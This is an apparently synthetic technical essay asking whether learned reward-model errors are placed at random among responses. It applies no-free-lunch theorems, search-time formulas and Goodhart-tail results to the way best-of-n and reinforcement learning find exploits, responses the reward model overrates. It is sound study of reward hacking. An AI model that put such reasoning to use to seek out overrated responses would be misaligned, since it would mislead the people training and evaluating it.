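# Are learned reward-model errors invariant under permutation of inputs?

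## Reward models, their errors and the question

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how well people would like that response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. A language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use the reward model in this last step because it costs less than having people judge every answer. However, it gives some bad answers high scores, and optimization can find them. The question is whether these errors are spread among the possible answers as if at random, or in a pattern that a search could follow.

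### How comparisons become scores

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Engineers take a language model and attach a small linear layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Each training example holds a prompt, the response a person chose and the response that person rejected. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices. If two responses to a prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

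P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the examples. This raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, strongly when the rejected response scores higher and hardly at all when the chosen one already leads by a wide margin.

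*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives two example answers to a prompt about why leaves change color in autumn. Answer A is long, full of bold type, and wrong, because it refers to a nonexistent "autumn hormone". Answer B is short and correct. FsfairX, a public reward model, gives A a score of −3.0312 and B a score of −3.0468. The difference is 0.0156, and σ(0.0156) is about 0.504, so the model predicts a 50.4% chance that a person would prefer the false answer. If this pair were in the training data with B as the human choice, its loss would be 0.701, slightly worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for each answer. If B scored 2 points higher than A, the loss would be 0.127.

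Developers use the finished score in two main ways. Both start from a policy, the language model whose outputs the reward model scores. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses from it and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the expected score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the optimized policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one response scores β higher than another, its probability relative to the other therefore rises by a factor of about 2.7, whether or not the higher score is correct.

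Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compute as log n − (n − 1)/n in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It is about 6 nats for a thousand draws and 10 nats for sixty thousand.

### Defining the error

Let x stand for a whole input, meaning a prompt together with one response. Write R̂(x) for the reward model's score and R*(x) for the true judgment, the score the response would get from the human judgment that the reward model is meant to copy. The error is

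e(x) = R̂(x) − R*(x).

A positive error means that the reward model overrates the response. Subtracting the true reward from the learned reward makes sense only if both are on the same scale, and preference data do not determine that scale. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change any predicted choice, and collecting more comparisons does not determine the constant. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

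Raw scores from different reward models differ widely in practice. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten public reward models score every token (a word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Across the tokens that all ten share, the models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, and their variances from under 0.001 to about 12. Subtracting one model's scores from another's would mostly measure the difference in their scoring conventions.

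A constant offset does little harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the case R̂ = R* + c, where every score is off by the same amount but the ranking is correct, so best-of-n still picks the best response. A difference in scale is more misleading. If R̂ = 2R*, the ranking is again correct, but the error e equals R*, so a test for patterns in e would find those of human taste rather than mistakes by the reward model. An offset that varies between prompts also creates patterns in e, because all responses to the same prompt share an error.

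Researchers therefore normalize scores before subtracting them. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, scaled the scores that served as true judgment to a variance of one, and rescaled the reward model's scores until its predicted probabilities fitted a validation set. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) subtracts each side's mean and defines an error only where the two sides share a rating scale. Centering scores separately for each prompt is safest for a study of where errors lie.

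Even then, the choice of unit affects the error. If R̂ and R* are each scaled to have variance one, the covariance of e with R* equals their correlation minus one, which is negative unless the two are perfectly correlated. Good answers will then look underrated on average and bad ones overrated, whatever the reward model has learned. Finding that the error depends on true quality is therefore weaker evidence of a pattern than finding that it depends on something else, such as the response's length.

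### What stands in for true judgment

Nobody has a table of true reward values (R*). Wahi calls true reward an idealization and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures. Three substitutes for R* are common.

One is a stronger reward model. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learners of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It evaluates them on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, more than a million responses in all, which would be too expensive for people to rate. The advantage of this design is that R*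 is known exactly for every response. The drawback is that the gold model is itself a reward model, so any error it shares with the learner cancels in the subtraction and is measured as zero.

Another substitute is a language model prompted to act as a judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies training against checklists of criteria, grades each response once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger judge from a different model family. It warns that the stronger judge "is not ground truth" and declines to interpret the size of the gap between the two judges' scores. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini as the judge for the score that training optimizes. GPT-5-mini also judges the parts of the true reward that must be directly comparable with that score, and the larger GPT-5 judges the rest.

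Human judgments are the remaining option, and the closest to the definition. Choi and colleagues use items that several people have rated, and take the average of held-out ratings as the target. They explicitly define quality as this average, with no hidden truth behind it. In some of their tests, a single rater stands in for the reward model and the remaining raters supply the target. Christian and colleagues compared their ten reward models with data from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million pairwise choices among 7,530 people, things and concepts from Wikipedia. The users were asked "Which do you rank higher?", which is slightly different from the question the reward models had to answer.

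These substitutes distort e in different ways. A small panel adds more or less random noise, which can make a patterned error look patternless. If a gold model or a judge has a systematic bias, that bias enters e with the sign reversed and can create a pattern where the reward model had none.

### Exploits and the search for them

An exploit is a response with a high reward-model score and a low true judgment. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a study of models that write code, defines this with two thresholds, requiring the score to be at least one value and the true reward to be at most another. In that study, the score comes from an imperfect set of software tests and the true reward from a better set, but the same definition applies to reward models.

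A large error does not by itself make a response an exploit. For example, on a scale where typical answers are near zero, a response with a true judgment of −9 and a score of −4 has an error of +5, but no one who picks high scores will pick it. Excellent answers that the reward model underrates also have large errors, but they are missed opportunities. Wahi makes the related point that maximizing the score does not generally maximize the gap between score and true reward, because true reward also varies.

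How quickly exploits are found depends on the search method. Blind search chooses the order in which it tries inputs without using earlier scores or knowledge of the scorer. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (Wallace, 2021) contrasts its simplest form, which picks candidates at random and evaluates each, with search in the neighborhood of a candidate already found to be good. Neighborhood search of this kind is one form of guided search, which uses earlier scores, gradients or knowledge of the scorer to choose what to try next. A person who tries only long answers because they have heard that a reward model overrates length is also doing guided search, even if they never look at a score.

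Best-of-n is blind by this definition if the scorer did not influence the policy, because the scores are used only to select a sample after all of them have been drawn. Reinforcement learning is guided, since each update depends on the scores of earlier samples.

Christian and colleagues scored every possible one-token answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model. The order of scoring makes no difference when every answer is tried. Even the smaller vocabulary allows more than 16 billion two-token answers, so for longer answers the team switched to a method that uses the reward model's gradients to decide which tokens to replace.

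### The exact question

For a given prompt and a finite set of possible responses, a permutation of inputs φ reassigns the reward model's errors among whole responses, so that response x gets the error that belonged to φ(x). In its loosest form, the question is whether this reassignment would change anything.

A single error function is invariant under every permutation only if it is constant. If two responses have different errors, swapping them produces a different function. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* lists all sixteen ways to assign the values 0 and 1 to four inputs, and only two, all zeros and all ones, stay the same under every permutation. A constant error is Wahi's harmless offset, so no reward model that makes real mistakes has an invariant error function. The question must therefore concern something other than a single error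 function.

That something is a probability distribution over possible error functions. One can think of it as the spread of results from repeating the training with new preference data and a new random starting point. One can also think of it as the uncertainty of a person who faces one finished reward model and does not yet know where it goes wrong. The distribution is permutation-invariant if every rearrangement of an error function's values over the inputs is as probable as the original:

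p(e) = p(e∘φ) for every error function e and every permutation φ.

Suppose a reward model overrates exactly one of four responses by one point and scores the other three correctly. There are four such error functions, one for each response the model could overrate. If each has probability 1/4, the distribution over error functions is permutation-invariant. If the model overrates the longest response half of the time, the distribution is not permutation-invariant. The model makes exactly one mistake in both cases, but the probability that it falls on a given response differs.

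Invariance is a weaker assumption than independence. Independent draws from one common distribution satisfy it, as Igel and Toussaint note, but so does the example with four equally likely places, where the errors depend on each other because finding the mistake shows that the other three responses are sound. Under an invariant distribution, a searcher can learn from observed errors how many mistakes are left, but not which untried responses are more likely to contain them.

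Some current work makes assumptions of this kind. Aouad and colleagues, for example, treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from one normal distribution, and the growth law they derive closely fits their measurements. But their assumption is about the true reward R*, so it does not settle how the error e behaves.

A permutation here relabels whole inputs. It does not reorder the words inside a response or change the order in which a judge sees two answers. For example, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" are two inputs, and a permutation may exchange their errors while leaving both sentences intact. The order of answers can sway people and language-model judges, but a reward model of the kind described above scores one response at a time, so its scores don't depend on that order.

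The answer determines whether knowing some of a reward model's mistakes helps to find others. If the distribution of errors is permutation-invariant, known mistakes carry no information about where the others are, and by the no-free-lunch theorem no search method does better on average than trying inputs at random without repeats.

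## When no search method beats blind search

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible function. Few real problems involve every possible function, and later work replaced this condition with a much weaker one, the permutation invariance defined above. In the theorem, a searcher looks for good inputs to an unknown function f and learns about f only by trying inputs and reading their values. In the examples here, f is 1 for an exploit and 0 for any other response, and the search ends at the first 1 unless stated otherwise.

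### From all functions to invariant distributions

With |X| inputs and |Y| possible values, there are |Y|^|X| functions. Wolpert and Macready treat them all as equally likely and compare two search methods after the same number of tries. Each sequence of values is then equally probable under both methods. So is each result on any performance measure that depends only on those values, such as the best value so far or whether a 1 has turned up. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, on average, a method that always moves toward higher values is as good at finding low values as one that moves toward lower values.

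Only sixteen functions assign 0 or 1 to each of four inputs, so we can check them by hand. Whatever order a search tries the inputs in, it finds the first 1 on the first try for eight functions, on the second for four, on the third for two and on the fourth for one. The remaining function is 0 everywhere. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, compared all 24 orders on the sixteen functions, and the results agreed with the no free lunch theorem. On new sets of functions, built from sums and differences of the old ones, some orders consistently ranked above others.

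Häggström, in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, explains that picking one function at random from all of them is the same as picking a value for each input separately, as if by rolling a fair die. Earlier rolls don't help predict later ones, so no search method can beat blind search. But the same assumption makes the original theorem a poor model of a reward model's errors, since very large errors would have to be as common as small ones.

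In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that a smaller set of equally likely functions gives the same result exactly when it is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every rearrangement of each of its members. For example, the four functions with exactly one exploit form a closed set. If we add the function with exploits at a and b, the set is no longer closed, because exchanging that function's values at b and c gives a function with exploits at a and c, which is not in the set. When these five functions are equally likely, a first try finds an exploit with probability 2/5 at a and 1/5 at c, so the order of tries now matters.

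Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, removed the requirement that functions be equally likely. Their version uses the histogram of a function, which is a count of how many inputs have each value. In the four-input case the histogram is just the number of exploits, and it sorts the sixteen functions into groups of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. All search methods perform equally, after any number of tries and on any measure of performance, if and only if functions with the same histogram have the same probability:

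hist(f) = hist(g) ⇒ p(f) = p(g).

The histograms can have any probabilities. For example, there may be a 90% chance of one exploit and a 10% chance of two, as long as the four functions with one exploit each have a probability of 22.5% and the six with two each have a probability of about 1.7%.

This condition is another way of stating permutation invariance. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, prove that two functions have the same histogram exactly when one is a rearrangement of the other. Streeter (2003) independently proved the same theorem in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result*. Probability theorists had long called values with this property exchangeable, as English acknowledges in later notes to *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers* (1996).

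### What the theorem takes for granted

The sets of inputs and values must be finite. Reward models satisfy this in practice because a length limit makes the number of possible responses finite, and a computer stores each score in a fixed number of bits.

Many real search methods return to inputs they have already tried, but Wolpert and Macready count only new tries. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) shows that a search with repeats is equivalent to a search without repeats over a larger set, in which some inputs are copies of others. A copy must have the same value as its original, but rearranging the values can make the two differ, so the larger problem is not closed under permutation. The same happens when two codes stand for the same response, because a search that never repeats a code may still repeat a response.

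The search method also has no information about f except its values at the inputs already tried. Gradients provide more information, so the theorem does not cover the gradient-based search that Christian and colleagues used for longer answers. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch-and-bound methods for a similar reason, because these use the costs of partial solutions. The comparison does not include computing time, so a method that takes an hour to choose each input counts as equal to one that takes a second.

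Finally, the choice of method must not depend on f beyond what the distribution p already expresses. The theorem can still apply to a finished reward model whose owner has all its weights because, as Wolpert and Macready point out, a person can have a complete specification of a function without knowing where its highest point is.

### Why the values seen so far do not help

Suppose that a searcher has tried some inputs and recorded their values, and let u and v be two inputs that remain. Take any function that fits the record and has the value y at u, and exchange its values at u and v. The new function still fits the record, because the exchange does not touch the inputs already tried, and it has the value y at v. Under invariance the two functions are equally probable. Every function with y at u has exactly one such partner with y at v, so adding up the probabilities gives

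P(f(u) = y | record) = P(f(v) = y | record).

The record therefore gives no reason to prefer one untried input to another. Streeter proves that all search methods perform equally well if and only if this equation holds for every possible record.

English's argument gives a quick way to get from a single step to a whole search. Choose any sequence of values y₁, …, yₘ. A method that makes no random choices would respond to these values by trying a definite list of inputs x₁, …, xₘ, so the probability that its user sees the sequence is

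P(f(x₁) = y₁, …, f(xₘ) = yₘ).

Another method would try a different list of inputs, but some permutation turns one list into the other, so invariance makes the two probabilities equal. Since this is true of every sequence, the methods have the same chance of finding an exploit within m tries, for every m. A randomized method is a random mixture of deterministic ones, so it has the same chance too.

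To prove the converse, Igel and Toussaint suppose that f and g are rearrangements of each other but have different probabilities. They choose two fixed orders of trying all the inputs so that the first order applied to f yields the same sequence of values as the second applied to g. Their performance measure gives one point for exactly this sequence and zero for any other. The first order scores p(f) on average and the second scores p(g), so their average scores differ.

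This half of the proof is correct, but it shows only that some two methods differ on some measure when invariance fails, not that reacting to earlier scores helps or that anyone finds exploits sooner. The measure used in the proof is whether a search produces one particular sequence of values over the whole input set, and nobody looking for exploits would judge a search that way. Both methods in the proof are also fixed orders that ignore the values they find.

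### Independent values are sufficient but not necessary

If a function's value at each input is drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability of the function is a product with one factor for each input. Permuting the inputs only reorders the factors, so the probability is invariant. The distribution need not be uniform. For example, each response could be an exploit with probability 1/10,000, independently of all others.

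English works through the earlier example of a single 1 placed at random among four inputs, where the values are not independent. Each input starts with a 1/4 probability of holding the 1. After one miss, the probability rises to 1/3 for each of the remaining three inputs. After two misses it is 1/2 for each of the remaining two, and after three the last input is certain to hold the 1. The searcher learns from each miss, and English calculates that the first value supplies 0.81 bits of information on average, the second 0.69 and the third 0.5. However, the probabilities of all the untried inputs rise equally, so this information doesn't help the searcher choose between them.

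Invariance also requires more than every input having the same chance of being an exploit. Suppose that exactly two of four inputs are exploits, either a and b or c and d, with probability 1/2 each. Every input is an exploit with probability 1/2, so no first try is better than another. But the distribution is not invariant, because the function with exploits at a and c has the same histogram as the two possible functions and has probability zero. A searcher who wants both exploits can try a first, then b if a is an exploit, or c and d if it isn't. This takes 2.5 tries on average, compared with 3 for the fixed order a, b, c, d and about 3.3 for a random order. The first value helps the searcher choose the next input, so a test for invariance has to measure how errors occur together as well as how often each input has one.

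### When knowledge helps

Return to a single exploit among the four inputs. If each input holds it with probability 1/4, every order takes (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 tries on average. Now let a hold it with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.1 each. Someone who tries a first needs

0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4) = 1.6

tries on average. Someone who leaves a until last needs

0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3) + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4.

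Trying *a* second takes 2.2 tries on average, and trying it third takes 2.8. A random order still takes 2.5, because *a* is equally likely to land in any of the four positions in the order. A searcher who correctly believes that *a* is the most likely place saves 0.9 tries compared with a random order, and one who believes it is the least likely needs 0.9 more.

Wolpert puts this in a general formula. A method's probability of success within a given number of tries is

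P(success) = Σ p(f) s(f),

where the sum runs over all functions, and s(f) is 1 if the method finds an exploit of f in time and 0 if it does not. The term p(f) depends only on the problem and s(f) only on the method. A method does well if it succeeds on the functions that are probable, and nothing else about it matters. Wolpert concludes that a person who has shown p to be non-uniform has not yet learned anything about which method to use.

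Suppose the searcher knows that one of the four inputs has probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, but has no idea which is which. Averaging over the four possibilities gives each input a probability of (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.25, so every search order again takes 2.5 tries on average. Wolpert proves more generally that all search methods tie when averaged over all possible distributions p. Structure in a reward model's errors therefore helps only a searcher who knows something about its form. In the example with two exploits, the searcher could use the first result because they knew what the pairs were, even though they did not know which pair held the exploits.

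### How long blind search takes

When all methods tie, the average time to the first exploit depends only on the number of inputs and the number of exploits. If n of the |X| inputs are exploits, Igel and Toussaint give the average number of tries as

(|X| + 1) / (n + 1).

To see why, imagine all the inputs in a random order. The n exploits divide the other |X| − n inputs into n + 1 stretches, counting the one before the first exploit and the one after the last. Each stretch has an average length of (|X| − n)/(n + 1). The search goes through the first stretch and finds an exploit on the next try, so it takes (|X| − n)/(n + 1) + 1 = (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) tries on average. With four inputs and one exploit, this is 5/2, the 2.5 tries found above.

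If 100 of a million inputs are exploits, a blind search without repeats takes an average of 1,000,001/101, or about 9,900, tries to find one. Half of searches succeed within about 6,900 tries, and about 37% are still going after 9,900. If the searcher draws inputs at random and allows repeats, the average is 10,000, so repeats add few tries when the searcher tests only a small part of the set. With a single exploit among the million, the average without repeats rises to about 500,000.

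In large sets, the number of tries blind search needs to find an exploit depends almost entirely on the share of inputs that are exploits. If one response in 10,000 is an exploit, finding one takes about 10,000 tries, whether there are a million responses or a billion. Blind search can therefore be effective when the target is not too rare. English calculates that, for any function, 921,029 random draws have a 99.99% chance of including an input from the top 1 in 100,000.

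The formula applies more widely than the theorem. A searcher who tries inputs in a uniformly random order needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) tries on average to find an exploit, for every function with n exploits, wherever they are. The formula is therefore a useful baseline for real reward models. Invariance is needed only for the further claim that no other method does better or worse.

### Distributions that are almost invariant

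Real distributions are unlikely to satisfy the condition exactly, so it matters what happens when they nearly do. Total variation distance, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose the real distribution p is within distance ε of some invariant distribution q.

Let A and B be two methods, and consider the event that A finds an exploit within m tries. Its probability under p differs from its probability under q by at most ε. The same is true for B. Under q the two methods have equal probabilities of success, by the theorem. Therefore

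|P(A succeeds) − P(B succeeds)| ≤ 2ε

under the real distribution, for every m.

For example, suppose the single exploit is at input *a* with probability 0.28 and at each of the other three inputs with probability 0.24. The distance from the even distribution, ε, is 0.03, so success probabilities can differ by at most 0.06. On the first try they differ by 0.04. Searches that start with *a* take 2.44 tries on average and searches that end with it take 2.56, a small difference. In the earlier example with a probability of 0.7, ε is 0.45, and the bound of 0.9 hardly restricts the difference.

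The bound limits the difference between two probabilities but not their ratio, and for rare exploits the ratio can matter more. For example, a million responses might contain one exploit. With probability 0.99 it is equally likely to be any of the million, and with probability 0.01 it is in a known group of 100. The distance from an invariant distribution is then about 0.01. A searcher limited to 100 tries has about a 1% chance of success by checking that group, a hundred times the 0.01% chance from checking 100 responses at random. Knowing about the group makes little difference to a searcher who keeps going until the exploit turns up, because starting there only lowers the average from about 500,000 tries to about 495,000.

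So if ε is small, the success probabilities of any two search methods differ only slightly in absolute terms. When blind search succeeds 50% of the time, that difference is too small to matter for most purposes. But when blind search almost never succeeds, even a slight departure from invariance can make another method far more likely to find an exploit within a small budget.

### How much a broken condition proves

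Igel and Toussaint also show that the condition almost never holds, in two senses. One concerns sets of equally likely functions. A closed set must include each histogram's functions either all together or not at all, so the number of non-empty closed sets is 2^H − 1, where H is the number of possible histograms. Four inputs with two values have 5 histograms, which gives 31 closed sets out of 65,535. With eight inputs there are 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷, or roughly 4 in 10⁷⁵. (Igel and Toussaint print a much smaller fraction for this case, below 10⁻¹⁷⁰, but it does not follow from their formula.)

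The other result is that a distribution over functions picked at random has zero probability of being invariant. Invariance requires certain probabilities to be exactly equal, such as those of the four functions with one exploit, and numbers drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being equal. Igel and Toussaint conclude that one cannot expect the conditions for a no-free-lunch result to hold in realistic settings.

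This is weak evidence about reward models because it doesn't distinguish tiny violations of the condition from huge ones. By the same reasoning no coin is perfectly fair, since its probability of heads is never exactly one half, yet a coin that lands heads with probability 0.500001 is fair enough for any bet that people make. The result also assumes that the distribution is picked at random, whereas the distribution of a reward model's errors comes from data, an architecture and a training procedure. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge part of this difficulty when they ask what would follow if the few closed sets happened to be the ones that matter in practice. They also say that breaking the condition does not lead to a "Free Lunch" but only ensures the possibility of a "Free Appetizer".

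Streeter notes that his proofs do not show that any method outperforms random search. Marshall and Hinton add that knowing a set is not closed under permutation is not enough to determine how much methods differ or which is best. If most methods perform about the same, they write, looking for a better one may be like looking for a needle in a haystack.

Marshall and Hinton also prove a result that needs no assumption about the functions. It covers performance measures that depend only on the distinct values found so far and never fall when the searcher finds more of them. On any such measure, and for any distribution over any set of functions, a randomly chosen method without repeats can be expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen method with repeats. This is because repeats waste tries, and a method chosen at random is chosen without any knowledge of the functions that could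 make up for the waste.

In their summary, they make the stronger claim that random enumeration, which is blind search without repeats, has the best expected performance of any search algorithm, for any distribution. That is true only if the competing method is also chosen at random. In the four-input example, a person who knows that input a holds the exploit with probability 0.7 needs 1.6 tries on average, while random enumeration needs 2.5. Random enumeration is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about where the errors are, but the result gives no reason to ignore what someone does know about them.

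Better arguments against invariance start from how a function is produced. They might use limits on how steeply it can change between similar inputs, or on the length of the program that computes it. Unlike the count of closed sets, these limits indicate what kind of structure a search method could use.

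## What optimization would do if errors were placed at random

An optimizer has no access to the error e. It works with the reward model's score, which is the sum of true judgment and error:

R̂(x) = R*(x) + e(x).

The no-free-lunch theorem can apply to the error e without applying to the learned reward R̂. True judgment has a lot of structure, since similar answers tend to be similarly good, and adding random errors doesn't remove that structure.

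### Why the score keeps its structure

Suppose four responses a, b, c and d have true judgments of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the reward model overrates one of them, chosen uniformly at random, by 4 points. The distribution of errors is then permutation-invariant. The four scores, in order, are (4, 1, 2, 3), (0, 5, 2, 3), (0, 1, 6, 3) or (0, 1, 2, 7). Swapping the first two values of the first list gives (1, 4, 2, 3), which cannot occur because a always scores 0 or 4. So the distribution of scores is not invariant, and some search methods do better than others. The average score is 1 at a and 4 at d, so someone who wants a high score and knows the true judgments should start with d.

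A response now counts as an exploit if it scores at least 4 and has a true judgment of at most 1, so only a and b can qualify. A searcher who knows R* exactly can skip c and d but has no reason to try a before b, since each is an exploit with probability 1/4. The exchange argument behind the theorem still works for larger sets, because R* stays fixed while the errors change places. Even if the searcher computes the error of every response tried, those errors give no information about which untried responses the reward model overrates.

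Knowing R* saves some tries. If one response in five is bad enough to count as an exploit, skipping the rest makes the search about five times faster. Responses just under the quality limit are also better candidates than terrible ones, because a smaller error lifts them to the required score. Neither saving requires knowing anything about where the errors are.

If errors were placed at random, a search guided by the score would usually find fewer exploits than a blind search with the same number of tries. A high score would be evidence that similar responses are good, but not that the reward model overrates them. The guided search would therefore mostly move toward good responses, which by definition are not exploits.

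### Errors unrelated to quality can still have a pattern

If invariance holds with R* fixed, every response has the same expected error, regardless of its quality. In any one reward model, error will still correlate with quality by chance, typically with a correlation of size 1/√(N − 1) for N responses. That is about 0.011 for the 8,192 responses per prompt that Aouad and colleagues used. A much larger correlation would count against invariance, unless it came from the choice of units.

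Errors can be uncorrelated with quality without being placed at random. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers by one point, and it scores four answers: one short and good, one short and bad, one long and good, and one long and bad. The error is uncorrelated with quality, but anyone who knows about the length bias can exploit it directly by choosing the long, bad answer.

Best-of-n results cannot show whether errors are placed at random or follow a pattern such as length. The average gain depends on how often the policy produces each combination of true quality and error, not on which responses have them. Errors that follow length therefore give the same average gain as randomly placed errors, if they have the same sizes and are equally unrelated to quality. So the close fit of Aouad and colleagues' growth law, with R² values of about 0.95 to 0.99, is not evidence that the errors are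 patternless.

### How much of a high score is error

Suppose that true judgment and error are independent and normally distributed over the policy's responses, with averages of zero and standard deviations σR and σe. The variance of the score is σR² + σe². The covariance of the error with the score is σe², because R* is unrelated to the error and adds nothing. For normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so the expected error at a score of r is

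E[e | R̂ = r] = r · σe² / (σe² + σR²).

Gao and colleagues prove the matching formula for the true reward, with σR² in the numerator. They interpret this to mean that optimization partly improves the true reward and partly selects for noise, in proportion to the variance of each.

With σR = 1 and σe = 0.5, on average one fifth of a high score is error. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the score's standard deviation is √1.25, or about 1.12. Best-of-1,000 selection therefore raises the score by about 3.6, of which about 2.9 is real and 0.7 is error. Selection with a perfect reward model would gain about 3.2, so the errors reduce the real gain by about 0.3. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes of error.

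| σe (with σR = 1) | Gain in score | Part that is error | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 0 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 0.72 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 5.80 | 1.45 |

Even when errors vary twice as much as quality, choosing the highest-scoring response improves the answer on average. Drawing more responses raises the winner's average quality and average error in the same ratio, so true quality never declines on average. Exploits are very rare among winning responses when errors are small. In the second row, a response with the average winning score has an expected true judgment of 2.90 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so a worse-than-average response would be more than six standard deviations below that expectation. In the last row, about 5% of responses with the average winning score are worse than average.

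Results for single prompts are less orderly than these averages. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as n grows. With 10 draws, the winner is "A sponge", with a score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it is a sentence about a tornado, with a score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it is a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's.

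### Rare errors can be hard to find and still do damage

The normal model specifies both the sizes of the errors and their placement. Invariance restricts only the placement, so it limits how easily a search finds exploits but not how bad they are. Suppose that the reward model overrates one response in 10,000 by 100 points, scores all others correctly, and places these mistakes at random. No search method can do better than chance at finding them. But once one appears among the n draws, it outscores every correctly scored response, even though its true quality is only average.

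If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, best-of-1,000 gains about 2.9 in true quality, because fewer than one in ten sets of draws contains an overrated response. Best-of-10,000 gains 1.6, and best-of-30,000 gains only 0.9. The gain then rises to about 1.5 with 100,000 draws and 2.5 with a million, because the draws contain several overrated responses and the best of these is selected. So optimization can make answers worse for a while even though the errors are random and the search does not steer toward them.

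However, if errors are independent of quality, selecting by score may fail to raise average quality but can't lower it. A response of quality v clears a score threshold t if its error is at least t − v, which is at least as likely for a good response as for a bad one. A clear drop in average quality below the starting policy's level would therefore be evidence that the errors depend on quality.

That floor is an average, and a single bad outcome may matter more. If an exploit is harmful enough, finding it even once in a million tries may be too often. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under conditions it calls natural, virtually any objective that evaluates outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. It also finds that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and gives valuable results.

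### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out which errors ruin optimization when error and true reward are independent. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how fast the probability of very large errors falls. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

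Two theorems cover keeping only the responses that score above a threshold and raising that threshold without limit. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and true reward has no upper bound, the average true reward of the kept responses grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, by a slightly stricter definition, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true reward, the average true reward of the kept responses approaches the average for all responses. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The results differ because a high sum of two normal variables usually comes from both being fairly large, while a high sum that includes a heavy-tailed error usually comes from one enormous value of the error.

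*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes a similar progression. Optimization helps while the goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail grows heavier, further optimization first stops helping and then lowers the goal's value. If errors are independent of the goal, this decline can undo earlier gains but can't take the goal's average value below its starting point.

Under the usual KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(R̂/β), which is the product of exp(R*/β) and exp(e/β). Because these two factors are independent, the distribution of true reward changes exactly as it would if the policy were optimized against R* itself. With σR = 1, σe = 0.5 and β = 0.5, true reward rises by 2 and the error by 0.5. The KL divergence from the initial policy is 2.5 nats, compared with 2 nats under a perfect reward model, so the errors increase the divergence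 without reducing the improvement in true reward.

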